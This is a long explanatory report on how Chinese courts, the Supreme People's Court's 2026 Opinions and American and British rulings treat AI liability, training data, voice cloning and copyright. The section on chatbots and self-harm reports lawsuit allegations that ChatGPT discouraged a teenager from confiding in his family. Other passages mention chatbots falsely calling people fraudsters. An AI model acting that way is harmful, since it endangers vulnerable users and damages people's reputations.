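|---|---|
| A company scraped a rival's short videos, user data and comments on a large scale and showed them to the public | Unfair competition, because the copy largely replaced the original service |
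| A platform let users bring their own data from another platform | Lawful with explicit consent and within expected limits |
| A business collected factory prices that manufacturers had disclosed | Lawful, because public prices are not trade secrets |
| An education app made users state their job and level of English | Consent invalid, because only a phone number was essential |
| A "buy now, pay later" firm collected credit data | Lawful with conspicuous notices and minimal collection |
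| A losing party handed over only the password of an online account | Insufficient, because the registered identity and phone number must change too |

The scraping case matters most to developers, who need large amounts of text and video. The defendant republished the material it took, but a language model trained on the same comments would not normally display them, so its developer could argue that its case is different. That argument would be harder to make for a shopping assistant that summarises a review site so well that people stop visiting the site. The guiding case doesn't settle whether a summary can count as a substitute for the original service. The education case is easier to apply. If a chatbot refuses to open an account until the user gives an age, job and income, its developer should be able to show that the service needs each answer.

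### The "margin for error"

In March 2026 Zhang Jun, the SPC's president, told the national legislature that the courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation". According to *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang 2026), his work report described an unnamed case in which a generative AI service's error was not an infringement because the developer had exercised due diligence and caused no actual harm. The description matches Liang's case. Zhang also promised "resolute legal regulation" of people who use AI to infringe others' rights.

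When courts tolerate errors, someone still has to bear the harm. The court newspaper praised the Nanjing judges for not letting the risk of one case discourage a young industry, but the lawyer received no money. 法治网's *舆论关注"人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案"* (2026) collects conflicting reactions. Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, welcomed the room the ruling left for trial and improvement. Others, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, argued that the law should not simply ask the public to "tolerate errors" when the damage to a person's reputation is real and serious.

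One could also object to the choice of example. The SPC illustrated its policy with a user who had lost nothing, the easiest kind of case in which to excuse a developer. Li and colleagues themselves call the principles behind the copyright rulings "industry-oriented", though not as a criticism. The awards also suggest that the courts favoured industry, since the Guangzhou court granted about 3 per cent of the claim and the Hangzhou courts 10 per cent.

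The Beijing selection does not fit this objection. In five of its eight cases a company lost to an individual, and only one cleared a platform outright. The courts have also prominently publicized Baidu's defeat. The bias seems to lie in the remedies. Developers lose fairly often but usually pay little, and for many of them an order to filter output or change a product will cost more than the damages. A small award may also reflect weak evidence of loss, as it did in Nanjing, rather than sympathy for the industry.

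### How consistent the signals are

The rulings are most consistent on the defence that technology is neutral. The companies behind Tentacle AI, the companion app and the review-writing tool, along with Baidu, all argued that they merely supplied a service or a tool, and all lost. In each case the judges could point to how the company had shaped the result, by featuring the pictures, organising the users, tailoring the product to a target or composing the statement. The chatbot provider in Hangzhou had done nothing comparable, and neither had the Shanghai platform, as far as the published accounts show. Before launch, a developer can check whether it is shaping results in a similar way. This test predicts most of the outcomes better than the legal labels do.

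It does not predict the Guangzhou ruling, where the operator had only connected its site to another firm's model. It is also little help with products that now combine several of these functions. An assistant that searches the web, writes a summary and adds a photograph is composing statements much as Baidu did, even if its maker thinks of it as a general chatbot with adequate warnings. For such products the Nanjing ruling is the safer guide, although the SPC chose to publicize a case like the Hangzhou one.

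The older rulings will probably become stricter in practice over time. The Hangzhou court measured reliability against the market average, so a provider's duty rises whenever its competitors improve. Baidu's excuse that the technology was in its infancy concerned an answer from 2024, and may be less persuasive for later answers. The safeguards that satisfied the Hangzhou judges in 2025 may fall below the average by the time another user sues.

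## How Chinese case rulings became national guidelines in 2026

On 7 September 2026 the SPC published its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*, which took effect the same day. Nine of the 24 articles deal with liability for harm, five with intellectual property, and four with court procedure and crime. The rest set out general principles and the courts' own working methods. Chinese judges had by then been deciding AI cases under general law for almost three years, and developers had to piece the rules together from individual judgments.

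### How the SPC drafted them

The SPC could have written a judicial interpretation instead. Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026) explains that the court intends interpretations to last, so drafting them is often slow. Opinions are quicker to write and easier to replace, which suits a subject that changes every few months. But opinions create no new law, as Zhao points out, so the SPC could not use one to grant AI developers an exception that the statutes do not contain. This limit explains several gaps in the text.

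A drafting group began work in 2025. The SPC's Research Office led it because the subject went well beyond intellectual property, though the division that handles intellectual property cases contributed heavily. According to 人民法院报, the court system's newspaper, the drafters collected the rules from AI cases in the People's Court Case Database. They also reviewed the most common AI questions on the court answers platform, where judges submit legal questions online. They studied foreign legislation and rulings, and consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments.

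The judges' questions were probably a better guide than the cases, because recurring questions show where judges are stuck. A published case shows a problem that one court has already solved in a way the SPC liked.

According to the Monitor, the drafters did not consult the general public, so people whose faces or voices had been copied had no formal chance to comment. Susan Finder suspects that the departments consulted included the Party's propaganda department, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. She also suspects that the SPC timed the release to fit Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda. Both inferences fit the Opinions' role as a policy document as well as a digest of cases.

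The SPC's adjudication committee then reviewed the draft line by line. It asked for the draft to protect the dead from unauthorised digital replicas and to state more clearly that courts would punish crimes committed with AI. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, told the state broadcaster CCTV that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether having any rules would hold the technology back.

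### What developers now have to do

Under Article 3, fault liability applies to harm caused with AI unless a statute expressly sets a stricter standard. People's Daily reported that the SPC wanted to avoid burdening a young industry so heavily that it stopped innovating. To decide whether a developer was at fault, judges should consider the setting in which people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, how much damage it could do, and how the developer's precautions compared with what was technically possible. The Hangzhou court had already used a fault standard in the hallucination case, and Article 3 extends that standard to all Chinese courts.

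By contrast, self-driving cars and other physical products with built-in AI fall under product liability because they can injure people directly, as the legal scholar Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译*. Judges assess defects by considering the product's purpose, its capacity to learn and how far the user controls it. Under the Opinions, if a car with assisted driving causes an accident, the driver, manufacturer and seller share the compensation according to their responsibility, or equally if their shares cannot be determined. The guiding case on the drunk driver had left this question open.

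The most practical provision for chatbots and image generators is the notice rule in Article 7. If the accountant whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster complains to the provider, her notice must include her real identity and preliminary evidence that the statement infringes her rights. If the provider does not promptly stop generating the statement, it is liable for the harm. Article 7 sets no deadline, so providers don't know how many days they have.

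The article also makes users liable if they deliberately trick a model into defaming somebody. Once the victim has complained, the provider must block the output and the prompts that produce it. Under Article 8, a victim can ask a court to order deletion or blocking without waiting for a lawsuit to end. Shen notes that such orders must not go further than necessary.

The adjudication committee evidently foresaw that companies might read Article 7 as permission to wait for complaints. Its members said that companies "cannot only profit without bearing responsibility", 人民法院报 reported. The committee said courts may apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code if a provider ignores obvious infringement. Under that article, an online service that knew or should have known that a user was infringing, and took no action, is jointly liable with the user even without a complaint. Lawyers call this the red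 flag rule.

The SPC's red flag rule appears in the court's newspaper and in an explanatory article by the drafters but has no article of its own, so a developer who read only the 24 articles would miss it. Article 1197 was also written for platforms whose users post infringing material, so it fits a user-uploaded Ultraman add-on much better than a false criminal record that a chatbot composed itself. For the false record, a judge could reach the same result through Article 3 by finding that the provider should have foreseen the error, much as the Nanjing courts did with Baidu.

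Article 6 generally allows developers to train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, as long as the use is reasonable in scope and the person has not expressly refused. If the training would significantly affect the person's rights, the developer needs consent where the law requires it. Judges decide what is reasonable by considering how sensitive the information is, whether the model needs it, and what the person could have expected when making it public.

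You Yunting (2026), an intellectual property lawyer, argues in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* that this mostly repeats the Personal Information Protection Law and leaves the hardest problem unsolved. That law requires separate consent for biometric data such as faces and voiceprints, which are common online. The drafters' explanation tells judges to assess the risk case by case. You Yunting reads this as a sign that the court wanted to allow training on such data but could not say so openly because of the statute. The drafters seem to distinguish learning what faces look like in general from learning a named person's face. You Yunting doubts that this distinction holds inside a large model, where only a filter on the output may separate the two.

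The drafters' explanation also gives an example that any platform can apply. A platform that has told its users it will not use their posts for AI training, and then does so, has probably gone beyond a reasonable scope.

In a copyright dispute over AI output, the copyright owner must first show that the defendant's system produced material substantially similar to the protected work. If the developer denies infringement, it must produce evidence about where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Li Jian, the Supreme People's Court judge responsible for intellectual property, told reporters that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence themselves. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that the developer's duty to produce it is the most far-reaching part of the Opinions.

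English readers could underestimate the evidence rule, because Zhao writes that a developer "may be required" to produce the evidence, while the Chinese text quoted by Yicai directs courts to order the developer to produce it. A developer with no records of its training data would therefore struggle to defend itself even if its model had never been trained on the work. Keeping records is also risky, because they could reveal unlicensed copying that the copyright owner had only suspected.

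Judges should reduce the liability of open-source developers after considering the licence, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. If a developer gives away code modules for building AI and publicly describes their functions and risks, a court may find it not liable for what others do with them, because it earns nothing from the licence and cannot control later users. The exemption, as 人民法院报 describes it, is for modules. A company that publishes a complete trained model, as many Chinese developers do, can argue for the same treatment but can't count on it. Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, says the boundary between open and closed models still needs clearer rules.

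### From one voice actor to Article 4

Article 4 prohibits imitating people's faces and voices without their consent, and its rule on voices can be traced to a single lawsuit. A media company hired a voice actor surnamed Yin to make a sound recording and owned the copyright in it. The company passed the audio to a software company, which built a text-to-speech product from that one recording. A technology company bought the product through a cloud platform and a reseller, then connected it to its own service without altering it. Yin discovered the voice in works circulating on several popular apps and sued all five companies.

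The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin in April 2024, according to Newsgd. The judgment, as translated by National Law Review, protects a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can link it to a particular person through its "timbre, intonation, and pronunciation style". The court listened to the product and found it highly consistent with Yin's voice on all three. It also held that owning the copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay compensation. It ordered the software company and the technology company that used the product to apologise, but found the technology company not at fault and awarded no damages against it. The cloud platform and the reseller owed nothing.

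The SPC named the ruling a typical case twice, once in a group on personality rights and the internet and once for the fifth anniversary of the Civil Code. The Beijing court meanwhile applied the test again. In 2024 a livestreamer had promoted a publisher's parenting books using footage of a well-known education expert and a clone of the expert's voice. The court checked the same three features and held the bookseller jointly liable with the livestreamer, because the bookseller could have reviewed the video but did not.

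| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | The software company clones Yin's voice and sells the product; Yin sues |
| April 2024 | The Beijing Internet Court rules for Yin |
| 2025 | The SPC's drafting group starts work |
| 10 September 2025 | The Beijing court republishes the case among its eight typical AI cases |
| 20 April 2026 | The SPC announces that it is drafting the Opinions |
| 7 September 2026 | Article 4 prohibits using a person's voice as training material, without consent, to imitate the same three features and generate a recognisable voice |

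The evidence for the link is that Article 4 lists timbre, intonation and pronunciation style in the same order as the judgment. The drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at that list independently.

The national rule came about 29 months after the judgment. The published account of the case does not give a date for the cloning, so the time from the cloning to the rule has to be estimated. If the lawsuit took the usual six months to two years, it began roughly three to four and a half years before Article 4, and the cloning happened earlier still. The lower end is more likely because the internet courts work quickly.

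Voice cloning moved much faster than that. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample. In March 2024, a month before the Beijing ruling, OpenAI previewed a tool that needed a 15-second sample. If a company replaces its voice model once a year, it will have done so twice by the time a rule follows 29 months after the judgment.

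The delay did less damage than one might expect from these numbers. Developers could read the ruling from 2024, and its test depends on what listeners recognise rather than how the software works, so it applies equally to crude and convincing clones. The words "training material" may fit newer technology less well. The software company in Yin's case built a product out of a recording, but many newer systems imitate a few seconds of speech supplied at the moment of use, without further training. A defendant could argue that this falls outside the wording. A court would probably reject that argument because the harm to the speaker is the same, but the Beijing judgment's broader reference to AI processing would have left less room for it.

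Article 4 also leaves out details that matter to companies. It refers to the person's consent, which implies that a licence from the owner of the recording is not enough, but only the judgment makes this explicit. It also omits how the court treated the five companies differently, so a business that buys a voice product from a supplier still has to read the case to estimate its legal risk.

Other cases reached the Opinions sooner. The offence in Guiding Case 271 took place in September 2025, and 12 months later Article 20 covered drivers who use an illegal accessory to evade monitoring. The chatbot in the Hangzhou hallucination case produced its false statement on 29 June 2025 (浙江法治报, 2026), a little over 14 months before Article 3 adopted the fault standard nationally. All three rules appeared on the same day, so the time each took depended mainly on how long the case waited for the Opinions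 to be drafted.

### Two questions left open

The Opinions do not settle whether AI output can be copyrighted, or whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian said that views differed widely during drafting and that the court's understanding needed to deepen. Yicai summarises the drafters' account of both disagreements.

To count as a work under Chinese copyright law, a picture must be a human creation, be original and have some form of expression. Judges and scholars accept this test but disagree about whether AI output can pass it. In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court gave the user copyright, but later courts demanded more proof. In June 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree reported that the Guangzhou Internet Court had refused to treat an AI illustration as a work because there was too little evidence of how it was made. Britain's 1988 copyright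 act has a provision on computer-generated works, so the drafters were not quite right to add that no country had yet legislated on the question.

One side in the drafting debate wanted to treat training on published works as fair use, or as no infringement at all. It argued that training resembles human learning, does not interfere with the normal sale of a work and usually does not reproduce it, and that getting permission for so many works from such scattered owners would be prohibitively expensive. The other side answered that models sometimes do reproduce works or generate material that competes with them, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the fair use provisions in Chinese copyright law do not cover training.

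The last of these objections was probably the hardest for the SPC to overcome. If the statute has no exception for training, the SPC could not create one through opinions. It could have ruled that training was unlawful, but the consequences for China's AI industry would have been enormous. Copyright in AI output is easier to leave to judges because they can apply the existing definition of a work to each picture.

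The drafters told the adjudication committee that, on both questions, they intend to guide lower courts first through reference cases and answers on the court answers platform, and to write a rule once there is enough experience. The committee approved. Article 22 directs courts to make full use of the case database. The Opinions also provide for higher courts to take over cases that could establish a rule, so a higher court could hear a training data dispute that would otherwise stay in a district court.

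The plan is sensible, but it has a drawback for developers because the SPC chooses which cases enter the database. The first reference case on training could involve a developer that copied pirated novels for a novel-writing tool, or a university that trained a small model on news articles. Developers would draw opposite conclusions from the two cases, although neither would settle the question for AI training in general.

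The evidence duty puts some pressure on developers to license their data. Li Zonghui, a law professor in Nanjing, told Shanghai Securities News in November 2026 that the source of training data had become an important factor in deciding infringement. Li suggested contracts with collective copyright management organisations, openly licensed material, and clear agreements in which users trade their data for cheaper services. The Opinions list the data's source as one of several factors to weigh when AI *output* infringes someone's copyright, so the interview's headline, which made it a yardstick for infringement, goes a little too far. A licence would help a developer in such a dispute, but lacking one does not yet make the training itself unlawful.

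### Whether the cases produced the rules

On one view of what happened in September 2026, exemplary cases are a testing stage. A local court tries out a rule, the SPC publicises the ruling as a typical case, other courts apply the rule, and the SPC adopts it nationally once it has proved workable. The voice-cloning rule followed this path almost exactly. The SPC describes the Opinions as a summary of trial experience, and its plan for the two open questions would repeat the process.

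On the other view, the SPC needed general rules because case-by-case guidance was not working. Zhao notes that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes. Fang writes that the lack of clear rules had often left victims unable to enforce their rights, and that the Opinions give courts a standard that goes far beyond guidance from single cases. The court's newspaper mentioned the two best-known hallucination cases together, one that the provider won and one that the provider lost.

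Comparing the main provisions with their apparent origins helps to decide between these views.

| Provision | Where the rule seems to come from |
|---|---|
| Voice test (Article 4) | The Beijing voice-cloning case |
| Drivers who evade monitoring (Article 20) | Guiding Case 271 |
| Fault as the default (Article 3) | The Civil Code, as the Hangzhou court had already applied it |
| Notice rule for generated content (Article 7) | The Civil Code's rule for online platforms, by analogy |
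| Public personal information (Article 6) | The Personal Information Protection Law |
| Evidence about training data | The drafters' view that only developers hold the evidence |
| Relief for open-source developers | A policy of encouraging open-source development |

Only the top two rows clearly began as cases. The most telling exception is the notice rule, which the drafters took from a statute, the Civil Code, because they thought that harm from generative AI closely resembled older kinds of online infringement. Cases had shown them that the problem existed, but in the reported reasoning, neither the Nanjing nor the Hangzhou ruling depended on a complaint that the provider had ignored.

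The SPC wrote rules mostly where judges already agreed or where a statute pointed to an answer, and postponed the other questions. It left out copyright in AI output, where lower courts had disagreed most openly. If its main aim had been to resolve conflicts, it would have started there, so the idea that conflicting cases forced it to act also has a problem.

The testing-stage view is therefore right about a few rules, but the SPC issued a document because general rules were needed too. Case guidance works well for a narrow question with a clear answer, such as how to recognise a cloned voice. It could hardly have produced the default rule of fault liability, which has to apply to chatbots, companion apps and image generators at once, including products that nobody has yet sued over.

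## What common law rulings tell AI developers

The SPC could postpone deciding whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works without permission, but American judges could not, because authors and publishers had already sued. By December 2026, American courts had issued several trial rulings, which partly contradict one another, and one appeal ruling, about a search engine for lawyers. Families whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have also sued, but the main rulings in their suits are preliminary, and several of the families have settled.

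### Bought books and pirated books

American copyright law permits some unauthorised copying as *fair use*. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to qualify if it is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The defendant has to prove fair use. AI developers argue that training is transformative because a model learns patterns of language from books and does not republish them.

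In 2024, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both sets of files in a central library and trained its models on some of them.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled separately on three things Anthropic had done with books. Training on them was fair use, which he considered about as transformative as a use could be. Scanning books it had bought was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one and had not distributed it. But downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, even if the company later trained on some of them, and he ordered a trial on the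 pirated copies. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for its users, so the ruling is little help to a developer whose model reproduces long passages.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria found the training highly transformative and said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), a news item on a site that tracks lawsuits over pirated books.

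The authors suing Meta claimed two kinds of harm, and Judge Chhabria rejected both. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but tests had extracted no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, but he thought this circular, because a copyright owner is entitled to such fees only if the use is not fair. He thought it a much stronger argument that a model trained on novels can produce so many competing novels that readers buy fewer of the originals, but the authors had barely raised it and had no evidence for it. Chhabria added that his ruling did not mean Meta's training was lawful, only that these authors had argued their case badly.

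The two judges reached similar results but disagreed about the law. Alsup dismissed the worry about competing books by comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria called that a poor comparison, since a child who learns to write cannot flood the market. On piracy, Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and so excused them. Alsup doubted that any company could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it.

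Suppose a developer downloads 100,000 pirated romance novels, trains a model on them and sells a service that writes romance novels. Under Alsup's reasoning, the training would be fair use and the downloading probably would not. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the downloading would matter little by itself, but the developer could lose on both the training and the downloading if the novelists showed that their sales had fallen. The developer could not know in advance which judge would hear its case.

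### What the Anthropic settlement priced

The trial that Alsup ordered for Anthropic never took place. In July 2025 he let the three authors represent the owners of about 482,000 books. American law sets damages of 750 to 150,000 dollars for each infringed work if the owner registered the copyright in time, and the top of that range applies to wilful infringement. Damages for all the books could therefore have ranged from about 360 million to about 72 billion dollars. Anthropic tried to appeal before trial, but agreed to settle in August.

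Anthropic will pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle the case, or about 3,000 dollars a book. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

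Anthropic's settlement of about $3,000 per book is four times the minimum statutory damages and 2 per cent of the maximum, so it reflects how badly Anthropic wanted to avoid a jury more than a book's value as training data. The payment is for piracy, since Anthropic had already won on training and would have owed nothing for a book it had bought and scanned. If a paperback costs ten dollars, Anthropic paid about 300 times that for the pirated copy. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it gives Anthropic no licence for future training and does not resolve claims about Claude's output.

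A developer should therefore buy or license its books, keep the receipts and not hold a collection of pirated files. Chhabria's more forgiving view of piracy doesn't justify risking a class action. But the settlement ended the only chance for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to review Alsup's distinction between training and piracy, so his ruling binds nobody beyond the parties.

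Other companies can and do cite it as persuasive authority. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, arguing that the defendants should not rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. It also argued that knowingly taking pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use, and that a real market in licences for AI training now exists. If judges accept that such a market exists, Chhabria's objection about circular reasoning will be harder to sustain.

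### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The only appellate ruling so far came from a much older dispute. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, prints short summaries of the points of law, called *headnotes*, above each judgment. Three University of Toronto students founded Ross Intelligence to build a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from judgments. The judgments were free to use, but Ross needed examples of good and bad answers to train on.

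The Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from judgments, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions because that was easy. They most often chose the passage that Westlaw had linked to the same headnote as the "great" answer. Ross's users never saw a headnote, but Ross advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms switched to Ross.

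Thomson Reuters sued Ross in Delaware in 2020. In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, left most of the dispute to a jury. *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that he revisited that decision in February 2025 and became the first American judge to decide whether AI training was fair use. Two factors favoured Ross, because headnotes are not very creative and the finished product did not display them. The purpose of the copying and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, and Bibas gave the market effect the most weight. He held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

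The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary on the opinion, Markus Brinsa (2026) concludes that the judges looked at what the model was for and gave little weight to the fact that it stood between the headnotes and the product.

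This ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, as well as later panels of the Third Circuit. Few of the big AI developers face their main copyright suits there. A developer sued there would try to distinguish the case, and could do so easily because the court stressed that Ross's system was not generative and created no new text. Even so, copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

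*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, Bloomberg Law, 2026) lists three differences between the Ross case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's AI was not generative, the headnotes it copied were less creative than most of the works in the other suits, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. The second difference does not help chatbot developers. Ross lost even though it had copied fairly uncreative text, so a company that copies novels is worse off on that factor. The strongest difference is competition, because Ross set out to replace Westlaw, while a general chatbot does not set out to replace a particular novel.

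The ruling also affects companies that do not see their products as similar to Ross's. For example, a company could train a service on a newspaper's archive and sell news summaries to the newspaper's own subscribers, or train an exam tutor on a medical publisher's question bank and compete with the publisher. The developer of such a product can expect the Third Circuit to be unsympathetic. It should also check how its contractors write training examples, because Ross did not contest on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying.

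| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Chatbot | Language models | Legal search engine |
| Was the training fair? | Yes | Yes, because the authors had no evidence of market harm | No |
| Pirated copies | Not fair to keep in a library | Excused because Meta used them for training | None |
| Competition from the product | Not a harm that counts | Could defeat fair use, with evidence | Counted against Ross |
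| Whom the ruling binds | The parties | The parties | Federal trial judges in three states and the Virgin Islands |

### The slow route to one answer

Because one trial judge's ruling does not bind another, Alsup's and Chhabria's views can both stand until the Ninth Circuit decides an appeal. Its decision would bind federal trial judges in California and eight other western states. If it disagreed with the Third Circuit, the US Supreme Court would probably take a case to settle the conflict for the whole country.

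Getting an appeal started can take years. A losing party must normally wait until the trial court finishes the whole case, and Chhabria's ruling left unresolved one claim, that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them. An earlier appeal requires the trial judge's permission and the appeals court's agreement, both of which Ross obtained. The writers suing Meta asked Chhabria for permission in June 2026, a year after they lost, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They argued that judges had already answered a new question differently, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on AI training since.

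The next major ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined copyright suits against OpenAI. The defendants have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. He does not have to follow the California judges or the Third Circuit, but he is bound by the appeals court for New York, which in 2015 allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool that showed short extracts. OpenAI's side relies on that decision. The Copyright Alliance says the Google case is different and was weakened by a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. The loser will almost certainly appeal Stein's ruling.

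The Ross case gives the best measure of how long all this takes.

| Date | Step in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Thomson Reuters sues |
| 2021 | Ross closes its service, citing the cost of the lawsuit |
| 2023 | Judge Bibas leaves most of the case to a jury |
| February 2025 | He changes his mind and rejects fair use |
| June 2026 | The Third Circuit hears the appeal |
| September 2026 | It rules for Thomson Reuters |
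| December 2026 | It refuses to rehear the case |
| About March 2027 | Deadline for Ross to ask the Supreme Court to take the case |
| Mid-2028 | Likely date of a Supreme Court ruling, if it agrees in 2027 |

More than six years passed before an appeals court ruled in this case, and a ruling that applied nationwide would take about eight. OpenAI released ChatGPT two and a half years after the lawsuit began. Oracle's lawsuit against Google over copied software code took even longer, from 2010 to 2021, and the Supreme Court decided it on fair use without settling whether copyright protected the code at all.

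Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" throughout. The court refused on 2 December, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, a report on a small technology news site. Despite that headline, Ross has only said that it will ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The justices accept only a small fraction of such requests, and they often wait until appeals courts have disagreed. If they refuse, the Third Circuit's ruling will stand in its region and the question will remain open elsewhere.

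### Getty Images and the model as a copy

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, the image model that Li used in the Beijing copyright case. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training the model on its photographs, but dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts.

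Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing. Under the 1988 copyright act, a business can be liable for importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article that would have infringed copyright if made in Britain. Getty argued that the trained model was such an article. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a downloaded model could be an "article", but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it does not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only part of its trade mark claim, because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with imitations of its watermarks.

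A High Court judgment binds the lower courts, and other High Court judges normally follow it unless they think it plainly wrong. For now, a developer that trains a model abroad has a reasonable argument that it can offer the model in Britain without infringing copyright. Getty took the ruling to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, but a decision in Getty's favour would remove that argument for every developer with British customers.

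Neither result would settle whether a company may train in Britain on copyrighted works, because Getty dropped that claim. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, warns against expecting too much from the appeal. Britain's copyright exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a commercial developer would take a real risk by training there without licences.

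The Getty ruling also depends on a finding about how the model in that case works. A court with evidence that another model can reproduce whole works on request might find that it does contain copies. A Munich court reached that conclusion about song lyrics in OpenAI's models a week later.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with its founders and Google. She claimed that the app's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers.

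Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims in May 2025. The defendants had argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the suit because the chatbot's replies were speech. Conway was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that early stage. She also treated the app as a product for the purposes of product liability where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had helped to develop the technology.

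A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit must assume the claimant's allegations are true. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. No jury will decide those questions either, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

Conway's ruling binds no other judge, but it shows that a free speech defence may fail to end such a case before the company has to hand over internal documents and let the other side question its engineers. Developers are safer assuming that a judge will examine their age checks, crisis messages and the chatbot's responses to distressed users.

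In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families filed seven similar suits against OpenAI in California that month. The Raine case appears to still be pending, and no appeal court has decided the questions it raises.

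One of those questions is causation. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, and OpenAI can argue that Adam's difficulties began before he used the chatbot. Another is whether chatbots are covered by Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. They may not be, because a chatbot writes its own replies, but judges have not settled the matter. The defendants in *Garcia* did not rely on Section 230 when they asked Conway to dismiss the suit.

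Social media companies have already litigated many of these questions. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram since childhood. Hers was a test case, or bellwether, for a large group of similar claims. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by attacking design features, such as endless scrolling, instead of the posts she had seen. The judge in charge of the group had earlier rejected product liability as a basis for the claims and let them continue as ordinary negligence. Conway, applying Florida law, accepted product liability as a basis for claims against Character.AI. The Meta verdict shows chatbot developers that juries will blame design for psychological harm, but not which features they could safely keep.

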